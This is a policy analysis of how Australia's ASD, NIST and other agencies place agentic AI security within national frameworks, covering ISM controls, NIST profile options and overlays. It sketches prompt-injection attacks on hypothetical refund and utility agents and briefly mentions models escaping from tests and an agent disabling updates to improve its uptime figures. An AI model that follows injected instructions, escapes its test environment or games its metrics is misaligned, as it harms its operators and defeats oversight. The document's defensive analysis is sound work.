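The claim that agent security shouldn't be a separate discipline, with its own specialists, risk register, standards and tools, is easily confused with the claim that a national framework shouldn't have a chapter on agents. A framework can add a chapter without creating a discipline, because the staff who follow that chapter may be the same ones who follow all the others. ASD put its cloud measures in a chapter of their own, for example, and a company doesn't need a second security department to follow it.

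Press coverage blurred the difference between a separate discipline and a separate chapter in a framework. The joint guidance says organisations should handle AI security within established frameworks instead of as "a separate or standalone discipline". GovConExec's *US, Allies Issue Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* reported this as advice against a "standalone domain", which sounds much more like advice against a separate chapter. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* kept the word "discipline" but reported that agents don't need an "entirely new" one, which is a weaker claim. CISA (2026) was milder still, mentioning only "aligning" the management of agent risks with existing frameworks.

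The agencies' advice is compatible with giving agents their own chapter in an established framework. They are advising organisations on how to run their security, not governments on how to arrange a framework. A chapter on agents would also keep agent security within the existing framework, as the agencies want. Their own guidance on agents is a separate document, and it refers readers to OWASP's separate list of risks for agents. The agencies also recommend harmonising "agentic AI controls" with existing frameworks, so they evidently expect such controls to exist.

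The Australian Signals Directorate's later actions fit this reading. It was still considering a chapter on agents about six weeks after the May guidance came out, and it later published separate guidance on the harness. The Essentials has no such chapter, but the May guidance didn't require that.

Still, the argument weighs against a separate chapter, because a chapter based on the line between AI and other risks may not last if that line is disappearing. By the agencies' reasoning, anyone who wants the chapter has to show that agents need measures that don't fit easily into the other chapters.

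### Supporters and critics outside government

In January 2026, NIST asked for public comments on the security of AI agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks rather than build a new one. It names Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the trade groups ITI and USTelecom, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as holding this position. Cybersecurity Dive reports that TechNet, another trade group, also wanted alignment with existing risk frameworks.

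According to the institute, however, almost all of these respondents want NIST to add overlays or profiles for agents to its existing documents, rather than rely on the general rules alone. On the scale from no mention to a separate framework, that is only one step below a chapter. Large technology companies also have a commercial reason to prefer extensions, because they have already spent heavily on complying with the current frameworks.

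The Box Commons, a small, little-known organisation, asked NIST in its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) to recognise behavioural safety as "a distinct security domain". It argues that a technically secure agent can still do catastrophic harm through behaviour that no infrastructure control would prevent. An agent that disables updates to improve its uptime figures is a small example of bad behaviour on secure infrastructure, but restricting its permissions would stop it, so the claim that no infrastructure control would work is too strong.

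Mackoul (2026), in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the Computing Community Consortium, calls agent security "fundamentally different" in many ways from earlier cyber security problems. Even if that is right, it does not settle whether frameworks should treat agent security as a separate domain. Hale (2026), in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, combines the two positions by arguing that security teams should reframe what they already know and that agents need their own identities, controls and accountability.

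Companies that sell security products disagree more sharply. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security attended a webinar in which Anthropic advised security chiefs to extend their existing tools rather than add a whole new layer. In *Your Existing Security Stack Wasn't Built for Agents*, he calls this advice misguided and says his customers are holding back on agents because their existing tools can't secure them. He acknowledges that Anthropic wants to remove an obstacle to selling agents. His own company also stands to gain if customers decide they need something new.

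### What a separate part would cost

Appendix A indicates how much a chapter on agents would duplicate. To be usable by itself, the chapter would have to restate nearly everything in the appendix, most of which enterprise IT and cloud rules already cover. The water utility's maintenance agent, for example, would be subject to three rules on how long a credential may last. Whenever ASD revised one, it would have to check the others, or the utility might face three different time limits. The chapter could avoid this by referring to the other chapters and listing only the additions, but it would then start to resemble an overlay.

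A separate chapter may also encourage organisations to hand agentic AI to a separate team. At the water utility, this would add one more team that might leave the agent to the others. SecurityWeek describes a similar pattern in security products, where each big technological change brings a wave of specialised tools that add complexity and scatter information among systems that don't share it. SecurityWeek recommends treating an AI system as another identity to manage. A separate chapter in a national framework can easily lead organisations to budget separately for agentic AI, and vendors would quickly offer products to match.

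Assessment would also take more work. In Australia, rating another area would mean collecting more evidence, and good evidence about agents is hard to get. According to the joint guidance, minor changes in wording can change the results of current tests, and gaps in testing make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". A high rating on a separate agentic AI chapter could therefore give a board too much confidence.

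A separate chapter on agentic AI would probably also go out of date faster than the rest of the framework. Least privilege dates from the 1970s and is still good advice. Advice on filtering prompts or describing tools depends on how agents currently work, so a government that put it in a framework would have to revise it often or leave organisations complying with measures that no longer help. Rules about what the harness must block are less likely to go out of date, because they don't depend on a particular model.

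### What it costs to have none

Without a separate part of the framework on agentic AI, an organisation may not notice that the general rules apply to its agents. A Cloud Security Alliance survey cited by TechInformed found that 82 per cent of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about, and 65 per cent reported an incident involving agents in the previous year. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, profits from such findings, so the exact figures deserve some scepticism. But keeping an inventory is among the oldest rules in cyber security. If even half of these enterprises had unknown agents, the general rule wasn't enough to make people look for them.

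Assessors have the same difficulty. Suppose a framework says that users should have only the access their duties require. An assessor checks the finance officer's account, finds that she needs every folder she can open, and passes the company. The assessor doesn't check the agent that runs overnight under her name, because it has no account of its own and the control mentions only users. An experienced assessor might think to ask about it, but others might not, so results will be uneven.

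Existing rules can sometimes cover agents just by extending their scope. Munera expects this to happen with the security rules for payment cards, where an agent with access to card data falls under the same rules as any other system with that access. He thinks assessors will increasingly ask who or what authorised each of the agent's actions. These rules don't need a separate chapter on agents because access to card data clearly determines when they apply. A general national framework has no equivalent test, so it would have to name agents somewhere.

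Munera recommends that organisations start with an inventory of every agent, with its privileges, its credentials and the tools it may use. A framework could require this inventory and a named owner for each agent in a single control. The control would fit just as well under asset management as in a separate chapter on agentic AI, and an assessor could compare the inventory with the agents running.

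## How Australia placed agentic AI in the ASD Essentials

ASD appears to be the only national cyber security agency to have publicly raised the idea of a separate chapter on agents, which it did in June 2026. It launched the ASD Essentials in October without that chapter. In between, it added controls on agents to the Information Security Manual that cover much of what Horlyck had in mind for a chapter.

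### The Essential Eight

ASD published the Essential Eight in 2017. According to iTnews, it grew out of the Top Four, a list of mandatory controls from 2012. The eight measures are to control which programs can run, patch applications, patch operating systems, restrict Microsoft Office macros (small programs inside documents), harden applications, limit administrator privileges, use multi-factor authentication and make regular backups. Organisations receive a rating from Maturity Level Zero to Three, and ASD has changed each level's requirements as attackers' methods have changed.

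A single rating is easy to explain to a board, but it is less informative when a cloud provider does some of the security work. Horlyck told iTnews that the Essential Eight's controls don't apply neatly to rented software or to responsibilities shared with a provider.

The list fits agents badly too, for other reasons. Patching protects the server that the phone company's refund agent runs on, and backups help the company recover from the agent's mistakes. Limits on administrator privileges help if somebody remembers that the agent has an account. But multi-factor authentication is designed for people, and an agent with a token doesn't use a login page. Controlling which programs can run does little either, because once the company has approved the harness, it can carry out whatever the model requests within its permissions. A company could reach Maturity Level Three and still have an agent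 that pays refunds to anyone who gives it a plausible story.

ASD could have revised the Essential Eight instead of replacing it. A proposal in GovTech Review would have added AI controls to the existing categories. Kayed's "Essential Ten" would have added two strategies, and in IDM's *Rethinking the Essential Eight* he also proposed updating each of the original eight for AI. Either change would have put AI into the list that Australian departments already have to follow, but it would have left the problem with cloud unsolved, and a short list would have grown with every new technology.

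### The June 2026 plan

In June, ASD proposed a series of chapters. Jayden Cooke, an ASD technical expert, told Information Age that this design would let the agency add new guidance over time. The first three chapters were to cover enterprise IT, operational technology (OT) and cloud. ASD opened consultation on the enterprise IT chapter and accepted comments through its partner portal until 12 July.

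Horlyck raised agentic AI only as a possible further chapter. The interview gave no date or outline for it, and the consultation was on enterprise IT, so industry had no draft on agents to comment on. Gliddon (2026) reported in *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series* that more chapters would follow and named OT as an example. There was no agent chapter in October, but these statements had not promised one.

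Horlyck also named ASD's Modern Defensible Architecture as an influence on the series. That publication favours several layers of defence around an organisation's most valuable systems over a thin layer around its whole network. The approach suits agents fairly well. An agent normally works inside the network with valid credentials, so a defence at the edge is of little use once a malicious email has reached the agent. A second barrier in front of the payment system may still stop the theft.

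### What ASD launched in October

The Australian Signals Directorate launched the Essentials on 15 October with the three chapters it had planned. It calls the enterprise IT chapter an evolution of the Essential Eight. The OT chapter is for operators of critical infrastructure. The cloud chapter is only for organisations whose technology comes entirely as software-as-a-service (finished applications such as email) or platform-as-a-service (which lets customers run their own code without managing servers). A company that also runs its own servers would presumably start with the enterprise IT chapter.

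The chapters therefore correspond to kinds of organisation as well as kinds of technology. A small consultancy that rents everything can perhaps read only the cloud chapter. Hardly any organisation could read only a chapter on agents, because even a company with hundreds of them has accounts, laptops and data to protect. An organisation with OT also needs more than one chapter, since a water utility has an office as well as pumps, and ASD has published a guide to help organisations choose which chapter "or chapters" they need. But the utility can give the OT chapter to the engineers who run the plant, whereas its agents may belong to five different teams.

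The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) dealt with AI in a separate publication, *AI considerations within the Essentials*. In the series index, ASD lists it as an overview publication, alongside the reading guide and the advice for senior executives, and describes it as an aid to understanding considerations for AI within the framework. In the launch statement's only sentence on AI, ASD says that AI-focused guidance will help organisations consider AI systems "within the context of their technology environments".

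These descriptions show that ASD wants organisations to deal with AI inside each environment, but not which measures it recommends for agents or whether the publication treats agents differently from chatbots. The title covers AI in general, so agents may be only a small part of the publication.

ASD's assessment guide is for organisations assessing how well they have implemented a chapter. The agentic AI publication is an overview rather than a chapter, so nothing in the index suggests that an organisation will receive a rating for how it handles AI. An assessor would have to consider agents while rating enterprise IT, cloud or OT, and might overlook them.

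ASD didn't explain in its launch statement why it gave agents no chapter. The agency may have decided that AI belongs in every chapter, or it may have finished the chapters on the three environments first. ASD said it would keep its guidance responsive to emerging technologies, so it could still add a fourth chapter. In early December 2026, the latest items on the ASD home page included a new edition of the Information Security Manual and guidance on testing AI agents, but no fourth chapter.

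### Principles, Actions and Essentials domains

The chapters share a model made up of Principles, Actions and Domains. Broadly, the Principles are general aims and the Actions are more specific things to do. A Domain, or Essentials domain, is a group of business functions and assets with similar risk. It is much smaller than a security domain such as enterprise IT, which includes identity services (the systems that manage accounts and logins) as one area.

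Agents could therefore have an Essentials domain inside each chapter instead of a chapter of their own. This would be awkward under ASD's definition, which groups by similar risk, because agents' risks differ. An agent that books meeting rooms poses very different risks from one that approves payments, even if both use the same model and harness. Under the definition, the payment agent fits better with the payment system than with the booking agent. Grouping by risk is a sensible way to decide what to protect first, but it spreads agents across the framework.

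iTnews reports that the Essentials sets out security outcomes and lets organisations choose how to achieve them, although ASD's examples can be quite specific, such as multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. Outcomes can cover technologies that their writers never considered. Suppose a framework said that only authorised people and programs may approve a payment. The refund agent would fall under that rule without any mention of AI. The disadvantage is that someone has to notice. Two assessors might also want different evidence, with one satisfied by the agent's written instructions and the other testing whether the harness blocks a forbidden refund.

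The order of work could also cause problems. Stephanie Crowe, who heads ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre, told iTnews that organisations should begin with identity services and the edge devices that connect their networks to the internet, and leave business systems and staff laptops until later. An organisation that followed this order mechanically might secure its agents' accounts in the first phase but not their harnesses until it reached business systems. Until then, an agent with a properly managed account could still follow instructions in a stranger's email. Ranking each harness by the most important thing it can change would be safer.

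Press reports disagree about how ASD will rate organisations. Information Age reported that each area would get its own maturity rating. iTnews reported effectiveness ratings backed by evidence, and quoted ASD as saying that its phases are not maturity ratings, because reaching one "describes implementation scope, not how secure the organisation is". The iTnews account is better supported, because it quotes the agency directly and ASD's description of its assessment guide also refers to effectiveness. For agents, a rating based on evidence is an improvement in principle, because the evidence can include direct tests of the harness.

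### AI controls in the Information Security Manual

While the Essentials was taking shape, ASD was adding AI to the Information Security Manual (ISM), starting with modest steps. ASD's *ISM June 2024 Changes* (2024) added a control, ISM-1923, directing developers of language model applications to address OWASP's top ten risks. Another control, ISM-1924, recommended checking the "perplexity" of users' prompts, which measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model. Some attacks add a string of near-gibberish to a prompt, and a high score can reveal them. But a fluent sentence claiming that a manufacturer had approved a new pump setting would probably score as normal.

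ASD's *ISM September 2025 changes* (2025) widened the perplexity check from language models to generative AI as a whole and recommended storing models in file formats that can't run arbitrary code. Three months later, ASD's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) withdrew the reference to OWASP's list and added a dozen more specific AI controls. An assessor can much more easily check whether a company limits the rate of queries to its model than whether it has "mitigated" ten broad risks.

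The main additions since then have moved from AI applications in general towards agents:

| Edition | Control or principle | What ASD recommends |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | ISM-2074 | A policy on the use of general-purpose AI |
| | ISM-2086 to 2088 | Checks on the source and integrity of models and training data |
| | ISM-2089 to 2091 | Monitoring of model performance, and limits on queries and resources |
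| | ISM-2092 and 2093 | Fine-grained permissions and role-based access for AI applications |
| | ISM-2094 | Filters against exposure of sensitive data and improper output |
| March 2026 | GOV-08 | Board accountability for secure, controllable and human-supervised AI |
| | ISM-2095 | No access for unapproved AI agents when staff use private devices for sensitive government work |
| | ISM-2103 | No training on an organisation's data without the data owner's consent |
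| June 2026 | ISM-2117, 2119 and 2122 | Use of suitable AI models in threat detection and security testing |
| | ISM-2121 | No software developers who lack the security skills for the task |
| | ISM-2123 | Secure deletion of prompts and outputs when a user removes a chat |
| September 2026 | ISM-2113 (amended) | Human approval before an AI application takes a sensitive or high-impact action |
| | ISM-2133 to 2135 | A unique identity for every agent, and a register of agents |
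| | ISM-2156 to 2159 | Minimal tools and permissions, distrust of outside content, and full logs |

ASD's *Information security manual March 2026 changes* (2026) contains the narrow control on private devices, which shows how older rules can fail to cover agents. An employee might be allowed to read government email on her own laptop. If she installs an agent there and lets it work through her inbox, the email reaches software her department has never seen, even though she hasn't shared her password with anyone.

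The same edition added a principle, GOV-09, that organisations should document which security responsibilities belong to them and which belong to their suppliers, partners and customers. Although the principle doesn't mention AI, it addresses who is responsible for securing an agent whose harness, model and cloud platform come from three companies, as well as who is responsible for securing ordinary products such as payroll software.

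This description of the June controls relies on Kayed's account in IDM. Three of the controls concern AI that helps defenders, so they have little bearing on whether agents need separate treatment. ISM-2121 is more relevant because, according to Kayed, the manual now uses "software developers" to mean both humans and AI. A coding agent therefore falls under the existing rules for developers, including those on threat modelling and scanning code for passwords, and ASD didn't have to write a parallel set. Kayed points out that the manual has no guidance on how to assess a coding agent's security skills, or on what evidence would show that its code is safe.

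ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) did the opposite with the word "user", replacing "users" with "human users" in 37 controls. One of them recommends that people prove their identity when they request credentials, which makes no sense for an agent. Both edits are reasonable because insecure code is equally dangerous whoever wrote it, whereas agents and employees prove who they are in different ways. A framework can decide case by case whether to extend an existing rule to agents, and ASD seems to be doing so.

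### The September controls on agents

In the September edition, ASD turned much of the advice in the joint guidance into controls. It recommends that every agent have an identity distinct from those of staff and other agents. A register should record each agent's owner and business purpose, its accounts, credentials and permissions, and the tools and data it can access. Munera thought organisations should start with this inventory. ASD placed it under system access and did not create a chapter on AI.

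ISM-2157 deals with confused deputies. When an agent calls a tool, ASD recommends checking both the rights of the user who started the job and a separate authorisation for the agent's current task. The agent may do only what both allow. The patching agent's harness should therefore refuse the malicious insider's request to delete firewall logs. The rule also limits the finance officer's agent. She can open 40,000 files, but if the agent's task needs only thirty of them, it can open only those thirty.

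The control is harder to apply when no employee starts the job, as when a customer's ticket triggers the refund agent. If the customer counts as the invoking user, the agent can't pay refunds, because customers can't approve their own. If the company's ticketing system counts as the user, its rights may be so broad that the control barely limits the agent. Most of the protection then depends on how narrowly the agent's task is defined.

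ISM-2158, the control on prompt injection, recommends treating any outside content an agent retrieves as untrusted, marking it off from the system's instructions and continuing to distrust it after cleaning. Such content should never be able to change access controls, tool permissions or the requirement for human approval. A harness can enforce all of this with ordinary code. The control also recommends preventing outside content from overriding the system's instructions, but no organisation can guarantee this if David C is right about current language models. An assessor should probably treat that recommendation as an aim and test compliance with the others.

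Even full compliance would leave some of the earlier gaps open. A false pump setting in a ticket doesn't change any permissions, so the water utility's agent could still pass it on as a proposal. The amended ISM-2113 would then matter most, because it calls for human approval before a sensitive or high-impact action. Under the earlier, weaker version, organisations defined which actions were risky, and the application flagged those for approval. But an engineer who approves proposals out of habit would satisfy both versions.

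ISM-2159 recommends centrally logging every tool call, external request and output in enough detail for an investigation. Even with these logs, investigators might still have to work out which ticket a false number came from.

Several new controls that don't mention AI would also help. ASD now recommends short-lived credentials for applications, and backups that nobody can alter or delete during their retention period. Such backups would have limited the damage at PocketOS. Another control prevents staff from giving third-party applications OAuth access to their accounts without an administrator's consent, which would stop an employee from connecting an unapproved AI assistant to her mailbox.

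These controls address both of Horlyck's reasons for a chapter. The identity controls cover non-person entities, and ISM-2158 covers prompt injection about as well as a written rule can. This is strong evidence that ASD could write measures for agents without a separate chapter. It is less certain that organisations will find and apply them.

### Finding and applying the controls

The manual's layout makes the controls easy to miss. ASD put the agent register under system access, human approval under system hardening, and the rule on private devices under enterprise mobility. The controls on tools, untrusted content and logs are in the guidelines for software development. A company that buys a finished agent might reasonably skip those guidelines because it doesn't develop software, and miss the four controls it needs most.

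ASD's *Using the Information security manual* (2026) explains that each control carries a marking for the sensitivity of the systems it applies to, from non-classified to TOP SECRET. A department can use these markings to find the controls for a SECRET network, but not the controls for an AI agent. ASD also warns against treating the guidelines as an exhaustive list for any one technology.

Organisations also have discretion over which controls to use, because the manual's risk-based approach lets a system's owner select and tailor them in consultation with the official who authorises the system. A department could decide that a meeting-room agent doesn't need a separate authorisation for each task. That would be sensible, but the same discretion would let a busy department decide the same for its payments agent.

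According to IDM, ASD marked the new AI controls as not applicable to the Essential Eight maturity model. A department could therefore reach its required maturity level without adopting any of them. Kayed takes this as a reason to treat the Essential Eight as one part of a wider strategy. He also advises organisations to revisit their existing security work with AI included rather than create "another isolated AI checklist".

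His advice makes sense for an organisation with a capable security team, but a smaller one might only get the work done with a checklist of a dozen controls. That checklist wouldn't have to be isolated, because ASD could publish a two-page list of the ISM controls that apply to agents, with the most urgent first, and leave the controls themselves where they are.

### Guidance on harnesses and testing

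The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has also continued to publish guidance outside both frameworks, including guidance on the agentic AI harness in September 2026. This subject matters because many of the September controls depend on the harness. A company that rents a model can do little about the model's behaviour, but it may be able to configure or replace the harness.

In November, ASD published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers how to test agents securely and reduce the risk of unauthorised access. Models had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. Like the earlier alert on misalignment, the publication let ASD respond to a problem within months, when a formal chapter might have taken much longer.

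The drawback is that the advice is spread over a growing number of documents. By the end of November 2026, an Australian organisation with one agent could consult the joint guidance from May, the ISM, the harness guidance, the testing guidance, the misalignment alert, *AI considerations within the Essentials* and whichever chapter covered its environment. A chapter on agents could have collected the most important measures in one place.

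### Australia's place on the scale

By September 2026, Australia had gone as far as including controls for agentic AI in the common catalogue, the third step on the scale from no mention to a separate framework. One of these controls, ISM-2156, limits an agent's tools. Cloud and OT are two steps higher because they have their own chapters.

*AI considerations within the Essentials* might move Australia from the third step to the fourth, which is a profile. It works much like a profile if it selects and ranks the framework's measures for AI systems. But ASD's short description of it suggests general guidance, and it covers AI as a whole, not just agentic AI, so the third step is the safer classification.

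ASD would need to do little to reach the fourth. The September edition contains seven controls that name agents or agentic applications. They would make a thin chapter, especially since most of them adapt familiar rules on identity, access and logging. But ASD could turn them into a useful overlay by combining them with the general controls on credentials, backups and human approval, and marking which ones a customer can apply to a vendor's agent.

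## How the United States, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union place agentic AI

The United States has planned more separate treatment for agents than Australia, but has finished less of it. NIST is writing a profile and a set of overlays for AI. Both are one step above Australia's controls on the scale from no mention to a separate framework. In spring 2026, NIST considered giving agents their own section of the profile, but said it preferred not to.

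### How the Cyber AI Profile works

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists 106 outcomes, called Subcategories, under six Functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through these outcomes one by one and notes what AI changes about each. NIST published this preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. It is voluntary and assumes the reader already has a cyber security programme.

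The draft has a "Secure" column for the AI that an organisation runs, a "Defend" column for using AI in cyber defence, and a "Thwart" column for attackers who use AI. Each outcome gets a proposed priority in each column, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational, which NIST says doesn't mean low). Where AI changes nothing, the entry is "Standard cybersecurity practices apply".

That phrase makes the draft a rough map of where NIST thinks the existing framework is enough. The outcomes on identity and access, which matter most for agents, are a good example:

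| Outcome | What the draft adds under "Secure" | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-01: manage identities and credentials | AI systems may need their own identities, and their actions should be traceable | 1 |
| PR.AA-02: check identities and bind them to credentials | Nothing: standard practices apply | 3 |
| PR.AA-03: authenticate users, services and hardware | Nothing: standard practices apply | 3 |
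| PR.AA-04: protect and verify identity assertions | Nothing: standard practices apply | 3 |
| PR.AA-05: set permissions by least privilege | AI systems may need new policies on permissions | 1 |

Megas and colleagues add that organisations should treat AI systems separately from other entities on a network and give them their own permissions and authorisation policies. NIST makes this separation within a single outcome on access, PR.AA-05.

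For PR.AA-03, the draft recommends giving every agent a unique identity and treating it as cautiously as a privileged user, but only in the "Defend" column, which covers agents that help with security. The phone company's refund agent belongs under "Secure", where the advice is that standard practices apply. This difference looks more like a drafting accident than a deliberate choice, because an agent that pays out money deserves the same caution. NIST may still have intended it, since security agents often have wide access.

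The draft also covers much more than agents. It omits a definition of AI by design, and it lists "automated and agentic systems" last among eight examples, after expert systems and search engines. A reader securing an agent has to work out which notes were written for other kinds of system, such as search engines.

### The request for a separate section

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which it circulated before an online working session on 5 May, reports that commenters on agentic AI made three kinds of request. Some wanted significant revisions, including a new section on agentic AI security. Others wanted considerations and examples for agents throughout the profile, and still others wanted them only in selected outcomes. The essay does not give the number of commenters who made each request.

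NIST turned the requests into three options:

| Option | What NIST would do | NIST's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a separate section on agentic AI security | Could be harder to apply and to keep consistent with the rest |
| 2 | Emphasise agents throughout the profile, in every Focus Area | Gives agents too much weight relative to other AI |
| 3 | Add material on agents only to the outcomes they affect most | Preferred |

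NIST's main reason for the third option was that the profile is supposed to be technology-neutral. It would mention a particular type of AI only where that was useful. NIST also said that readers liked the existing structure and that agents don't affect every outcome equally. These reasons are sensible, and the last is hard to dispute, because an agent changes a good deal about how a company manages credentials and very little about how it controls physical access to its server room.

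The argument about usability is weaker. NIST thought organisations might struggle to apply a standalone section, but under the preferred option a company with one agent has to search 106 outcomes for the ones that contain something new for it. Australian organisations have the same trouble finding the agent controls in the Information Security Manual. A short section listing the relevant outcomes would have helped, and NIST could have written one alongside the third option.

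NIST had suggested putting the rejected section in section 1.2, which sets out the profile's scope. It would have described agents, how organisations deploy them, and risks such as insecure access to tools. This would have been introductory material, much less than a chapter like the ones in the ASD Essentials. NIST did not offer a separate security domain for agents as an option, though some American commenters wanted one.

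NIST chose its preferred structure before it had settled what was distinctive about agents. In the same essay, it asked participants which considerations agents introduce beyond those for AI in general, and what gaps current practice leaves. If participants had identified many, a separate section might have looked better. NIST called the options proposals and took written comments until 15 May, so it could still have changed its preference.

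NIST's separate request for information on agent security drew more than 80 substantive comments, according to the Technology Policy Institute. Commenters most often favored extending the existing frameworks, which is compatible with adding a new section to the profile.

### What NIST would add on agents

The essay lists 30 topics, sorted by Function, that NIST might include in the profile. Many of them could appear in guidance on any software: short-lived credentials, encryption, signed components, and an escalation path among the security, legal and privacy teams. Its advice on prompt injection, which includes checks before a tool call or sensitive action, is close to Australia's September control.

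The topics under Respond and Recover are less familiar, and most guidance on agents says little about them. NIST suggests that organisations be able to disable an agent's identity quickly and suspend its access to tools. This is another reason to give an agent its own account, because if the finance officer's agent uses her login, the company can stop the agent only by locking her out too.

After an incident, NIST would have organisations revalidate an agent's behaviour before they turn it back on. Rebuilding an ordinary server from a clean backup and fixing the vulnerability usually makes it safe, but this may not be enough for an agent. If a customer planted a false note in the memory of a company's refund agent six weeks ago, last week's backup contains it too. The company could restore everything correctly, change every password and still have an agent that pays her whatever she asks.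 Running a few dozen test tickets through the restored agent, including one in her name, might reveal the problem.

NIST also suggests "fail-closed" behaviour where appropriate, meaning that a system stops when a safeguard is unavailable. If the service that approves large refunds goes down, for example, the refund agent should not pay any large refunds until the service is back. This is an old idea from safety engineering, and an assessor could test for it by switching off the approval service.

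The essay gives three criteria for how much the profile should contain on a topic: whether the topic applies to most uses of agents or only to risky ones, how much emphasis it deserves, and whether it is distinct enough to need its own text. Encryption would not need its own text. Revalidating behaviour probably would, as would setting permitted levels of autonomy, another of the 30 topics. The material that only agents need might come to a few pages, which supports NIST's choice, although so little material would also be easy to put in one place.

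The disagreement over placement may matter less once the profile is online. Megas and colleagues asked reviewers whether a spreadsheet or NIST's online reference tool would be more useful than printed tables, and NIST held a third working session on delivery formats. If NIST tagged every entry that concerns agents, readers could filter for those entries and see them together, much like a chapter, without NIST having to move them.

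NIST had planned to release a fuller version, the initial public draft, during 2026. By mid-November, its *Cyber AI Profile* project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no draft later than the one from December 2025. Nobody outside NIST can yet check how much material on agents the third option will produce.

### The planned overlays

NIST's overlays, which adapt individual controls in SP 800-53, would go into more detail than the profile. In an annotated outline for its January workshop, NIST (2026) planned five volumes of overlays. The first explains the method, the next three cover predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers, and the last covers agentic AI.

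That last volume covers both single agents and systems of several agents, as separate use cases. Digital Health Insights gives office copilots and coding assistants as examples of single agents, and describes multi-agent systems as several agents that coordinate on a complex workflow. Covering both in one volume makes sense because an agent can move between the two categories while it works. The travel agent, for example, starts its job alone and finishes it with two sub-agents.

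The overlays list only what AI adds. NIST assumes that an organisation has already applied the catalogue's standard selection of controls for moderate-impact systems. This avoids the duplication of a self-contained chapter on agents, but it also limits who can use the overlays as written. A federal agency will have applied those controls, but many private companies won't have, and the overlay on agents would leave them without the controls it builds on. NIST said it would revisit the assumption after hearing from reviewers.

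The outline works through eleven sample entries from the overlay on predictive AI, the kind that forecasts when a pump will fail or scores job applicants. One of them is RA-05, the control on scanning for vulnerabilities:

| Part of the entry | In the general catalogue | In the draft overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Monitor and scan for vulnerabilities | No change |
| Frequency | A blank for the organisation to fill in | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk |
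| Explanation | Written for IT systems in general | Adds machine learning frameworks, specialised libraries and model files to what the organisation should consider |

Suppose the water utility scans its systems on the first of each month and retrains its pump model on the tenth. Under the general catalogue, it could keep that schedule and leave the new version unscanned for three weeks. Under the overlay, it would scan again on the tenth.

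RA-05 is the only one of the eleven sampled controls in which the overlay fills in a blank. In the other ten, NIST changes only the explanation, and none of the eleven has a new requirement. For example, NIST adds that least privilege (AC-06) applies to non-human identities, including AI agents, and that the access they need will change over a system's life. An assessor could already have required all of that under the original wording. These samples come from one overlay, and the one for agents might change more. So far, though, NIST's overlays seem to explain the existing catalogue more than they add to it.

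One of NIST's explanations shows why agents need separate ones. For a control on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST advises checking incoming data for system commands, much as organisations identify SQL injection attacks. This is good advice for a model that reads pump pressures, because a pressure reading should not contain a command. It would be misleading for an agent that reads customers' tickets, where a malicious instruction may be an ordinary sentence. A single explanation for all AI would have to be vague enough to fit both cases.

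The agent volume is a long way off. NIST hoped to issue the first overlay for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it moved that to the quarter ending in June. It planned to release the remaining volumes through 2026 and 2027 and finalise everything in 2027, "pending available resources". When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, the latest document on it was still the January outline. The overlays will be optional, and organisations can adopt whichever suggestions apply to them.

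### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST has one programme entirely for agents, under its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* introduced it on 17 February 2026. NIST will support industry in developing standards for agents and promote American leadership in international standards bodies. It will also encourage open-source protocols and fund or carry out research on agent security and identity.

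The initiative contains no security measures for an organisation to apply. Its first two opportunities for public input were the request for information on agent security and the concept paper on agent identity, and NIST planned listening sessions from April on what was holding back adoption in particular sectors. The initiative's main purpose is to promote adoption. NIST worried that businesses would be slow to use agents they couldn't trust or connect to each other, and improving security is part of how it aims to address that.

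Even so, this kind of work could do more for security than another set of recommendations. An organisation can currently trace a sub-agent's purchase to an employee only if its products pass that information along. If the common protocols carried it by default, the organisation would get the record without having to read a framework. However, standards take years to develop, and vendors then have to adopt them.

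The initiative also shows that a government can treat agents as a separate subject without making them a security domain. NIST has research, standards work and a call for comments specifically on agents, but it still prefers to put the resulting advice into documents on AI in general.

### "Super Intelligence" in the titles

The executive order of 29 September 2026 required US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, websites, reports and policy documents. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies don't have to revise what they have already issued. Anyone looking for US policy documents on AI therefore has to search under both terms.

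NIST has followed both parts of the order. The project page for the profile is now headed "Cyber SI Profile", but the draft on that page is still titled the Cyber AI Profile. The overlays' project page now refers to "SI agents" and "predictive SI", so NIST's use of "super intelligence" includes predictive programs, such as one that forecasts pump failures. The published outline for the overlays keeps its old title.

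None of this changes which systems the documents cover, but a new legal definition could. The order also called for a proposal within 60 days on such a definition, including whether it should replace the current one. If Congress adopted a narrower definition that covered only the most capable systems, NIST would have to decide whether a simple ticket-sorting agent still belonged in the profile.

### Singapore's addendum

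Singapore has come closer to the separate treatment that some American commenters wanted. Its Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, with a longer companion guide of possible measures. The guidelines cover planning and design, development, deployment, operation and end of life, and the agency tells organisations to start with a risk assessment. It wrote the guidelines for AI in general, when few organisations had agents, and they have no separate section on agents.

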